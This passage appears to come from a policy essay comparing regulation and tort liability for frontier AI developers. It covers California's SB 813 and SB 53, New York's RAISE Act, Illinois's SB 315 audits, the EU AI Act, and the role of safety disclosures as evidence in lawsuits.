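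Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and the final text includes neither protection. Under the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the audit to a jury, but the jury can still find the developer negligent. Failing to meet one of these standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

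SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations. Developers may pay these organisations, but not on terms that depend on the audit's result. Nobody has to hire one before building or selling an AI system. The law therefore neither requires developers to get a licence nor shields them from liability. Their main legal reason to volunteer for an audit is that a good result might help them in court.

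BSA, a software industry group, objected that the law could create an expectation that companies need a state-approved verifier. Juries might come to share it. If most large developers had such audits and one did not, a plaintiff could argue that reasonable care included an audit. The voluntary standard would then affect even companies that had not adopted it.

### Regulation first or liability first?

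Van der Merwe and his co-authors would govern frontier AI mainly through regulation. They would use tort law to fill the gap until Congress passes adequate rules, and to support those rules afterwards. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation for the problems liability can't solve.

Weil thinks a great advantage of liability is that it adjusts to the risk without anyone setting a safety rule beforehand. Suppose half of Congress thinks a new model will do $1 million of expected harm and the other half thinks $1 billion. They are unlikely to agree on a testing rule that costs $100 million, but they might agree that the developer should pay for any harm, because the optimists would expect this to cost very little. But this works only for harm the developer could pay for. If punitive damages for near misses were used to deter a larger disaster, a jury would eventually have to estimate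 the risk that Congress couldn't agree on.

Liability also works badly when developers disagree about the risk. Suppose five companies have similar models, each of which would earn its developer $100 million but do $200 million of expected harm. None should release its model. If the companies estimate the harm at $50 million, $120 million, $200 million, $280 million and $350 million, their average estimate is correct. The threat of damages deters four of them, but the first releases its model because it expects to pay less in damages than it earns. Van der Merwe and his colleagues see this as a strong reason to require precautions from every developer, whatever it believes about its own model.

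Weil would rely on compulsory insurance to restrain overconfident developers. But a developer can ask several insurers for a price and choose the one with the lowest estimate of the risk, so overconfidence could still go unchecked. A jointly owned insurer would avoid this problem, but it would rely on a single judgment, as a licensing agency would.

Van der Merwe and his colleagues also fear that strict liability would discourage useful work, because developers don't receive all the benefits of what they create. Weil replies that governments can pay for those benefits through grants, prizes and tax credits, without letting developers impose risks on other people. He is right in principle, but some benefits would be as hard to measure as the risks.

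Weil's argument that strict liability rewards the search for new precautions is stronger. Regulators can only require safety practices that already exist, and developers who expected to pay for harm would probably adopt most of those anyway. But he makes an exception for a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability, and a similar exception applies to licences. An official can refuse a model because nobody has shown that it is safe, even if the official doesn't know how to make it safe.

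Speed is also disputed, because a tort case can take years or even decades. Weil agrees that courts would be too slow if they had to develop the rules themselves, so he wants legislatures to set out strict liability and punitive damages in advance. Developers could then respond to the expected cost before any court had ordered payment.

More troublingly, a negligence rule can discourage developers from studying their own models, because a report about a danger might help a victim prove that the developer knew about it. Van der Merwe and his colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, and treating this as evidence of care. Strict liability also reduces the problem, since victims no longer need to prove carelessness. But Weil's punitive damages would partly bring the problem back, because a jury would use the same reports to estimate how close the company had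 come to disaster.

Foreign competition is a problem for both liability and regulation. Ball thinks one bad court ruling could set American developers back by more than a month in a race with China where every month matters. Weil argues that regulation would slow innovation at least as much as liability for the same reduction in risk, because some rules would be too strict and others too lax. A safe American developer would pay little in damages but could still wait months for a permit. Supporters of regulation can reply that governments might agree to limit training and inspect each other's data centres, which would restrain foreign developers that American courts can't reach. But no such treaty exists, and rival governments would have reason to distrust one.

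If a government took over AI development, the threat of damages would lose most of its effect, but Weil points out that most regulation would have the same problem. A government can exempt its own project from a licence as easily as from lawsuits. Regulation still has some advantage, because rules can govern a state project that has no profits to protect. US nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, follow safety rules set by the department that owns them. But the department is supervising itself, and outsiders may never learn whether it enforces the rules.

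### What legislatures have enacted

By late 2026, three US states had laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. None requires permission to train or release a model, although the Ban Superintelligence Act would.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Center Forward (2026) reports that the law requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the act was written to fit with California's law.

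Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds a requirement that large developers hire independent auditors every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the audits, a year after the rest of the law begins to take effect. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiation in which industry had great influence.

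The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. But disclosure protects outsiders less than it protects investors. An investor who reads about a risk can refuse to buy the shares, but a hospital can't avoid an attack by reading the safety framework of a company whose products it doesn't use.

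The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. This power applies to models already on the market and does not require developers to get approval first.

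| Law or proposal | When it acts | Who can halt a model | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training, release and after incidents | Nobody | Disclosures can serve as evidence |
| New York RAISE Act | Training, release and after incidents | Nobody | Disclosures can serve as evidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with yearly audits | Nobody | Disclosures and audits can serve as evidence |
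| California SB 813 | When a company chooses an audit | Nobody | An audit is evidence but doesn't decide the case |
| EU AI Act | Training, release and after incidents | European Commission, once the model is on the market | A breach can help to prove that a product was defective |
| Ball's proposal | When a company chooses certification | Nobody | Bars most suits over users' misuse |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | After harm | Nobody | Makes careful developers pay in some cases |

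Some federal proposals would impose broader duties, such as the duty of care on developers in one Senate draft. Courts would probably find that developers already have this duty, so the draft would have the most effect if it also specified what care requires or let more people sue. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's draft law of October 2026 has similar thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Thresholds this high exclude ordinary product complaints, but they also leave tort law to handle most of the harms that courts are likely to see.

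### Disclosures as evidence

The state laws may have more effect through later lawsuits than through their own fines. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. If a jury found that the same failure had injured many people, it could award far more.

The hospital that suffered an attack by a criminal's AI agent would have to name a precaution that the developer had failed to take. If the developer's published framework promised to test every model for hacking ability, and an audit found that it had not tested this one, the hospital could cite the skipped test. It could also use other companies' frameworks to show what was normal in the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that tort law relies heavily on industry standards and established practices. An earlier incident report could show that the developer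 should have foreseen the attack. The hospital would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack.

Breaking a disclosure law is less certain to count as negligence in itself, because a court might decide that legislators meant to inform the public, not to set a standard of care. The framework would still be useful evidence of which precautions the developer itself considered sensible.

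This gives developers a reason to promise less. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise of 12 named tests, and an Illinois auditor can check only what the company has promised. Legislators could respond by listing the subjects that every framework must cover, or by requiring certain tests. Requiring tests would turn a disclosure law into a safety standard, which could become outdated.

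Incident reports could also help victims find out who harmed them, which most liability reforms do not do. But California keeps the reports it receives out of public records, so a victim may not know that one exists. The state also defines reportable incidents mainly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only costs a company money might not qualify, even if the company has no other way to find out whose agent was responsible.
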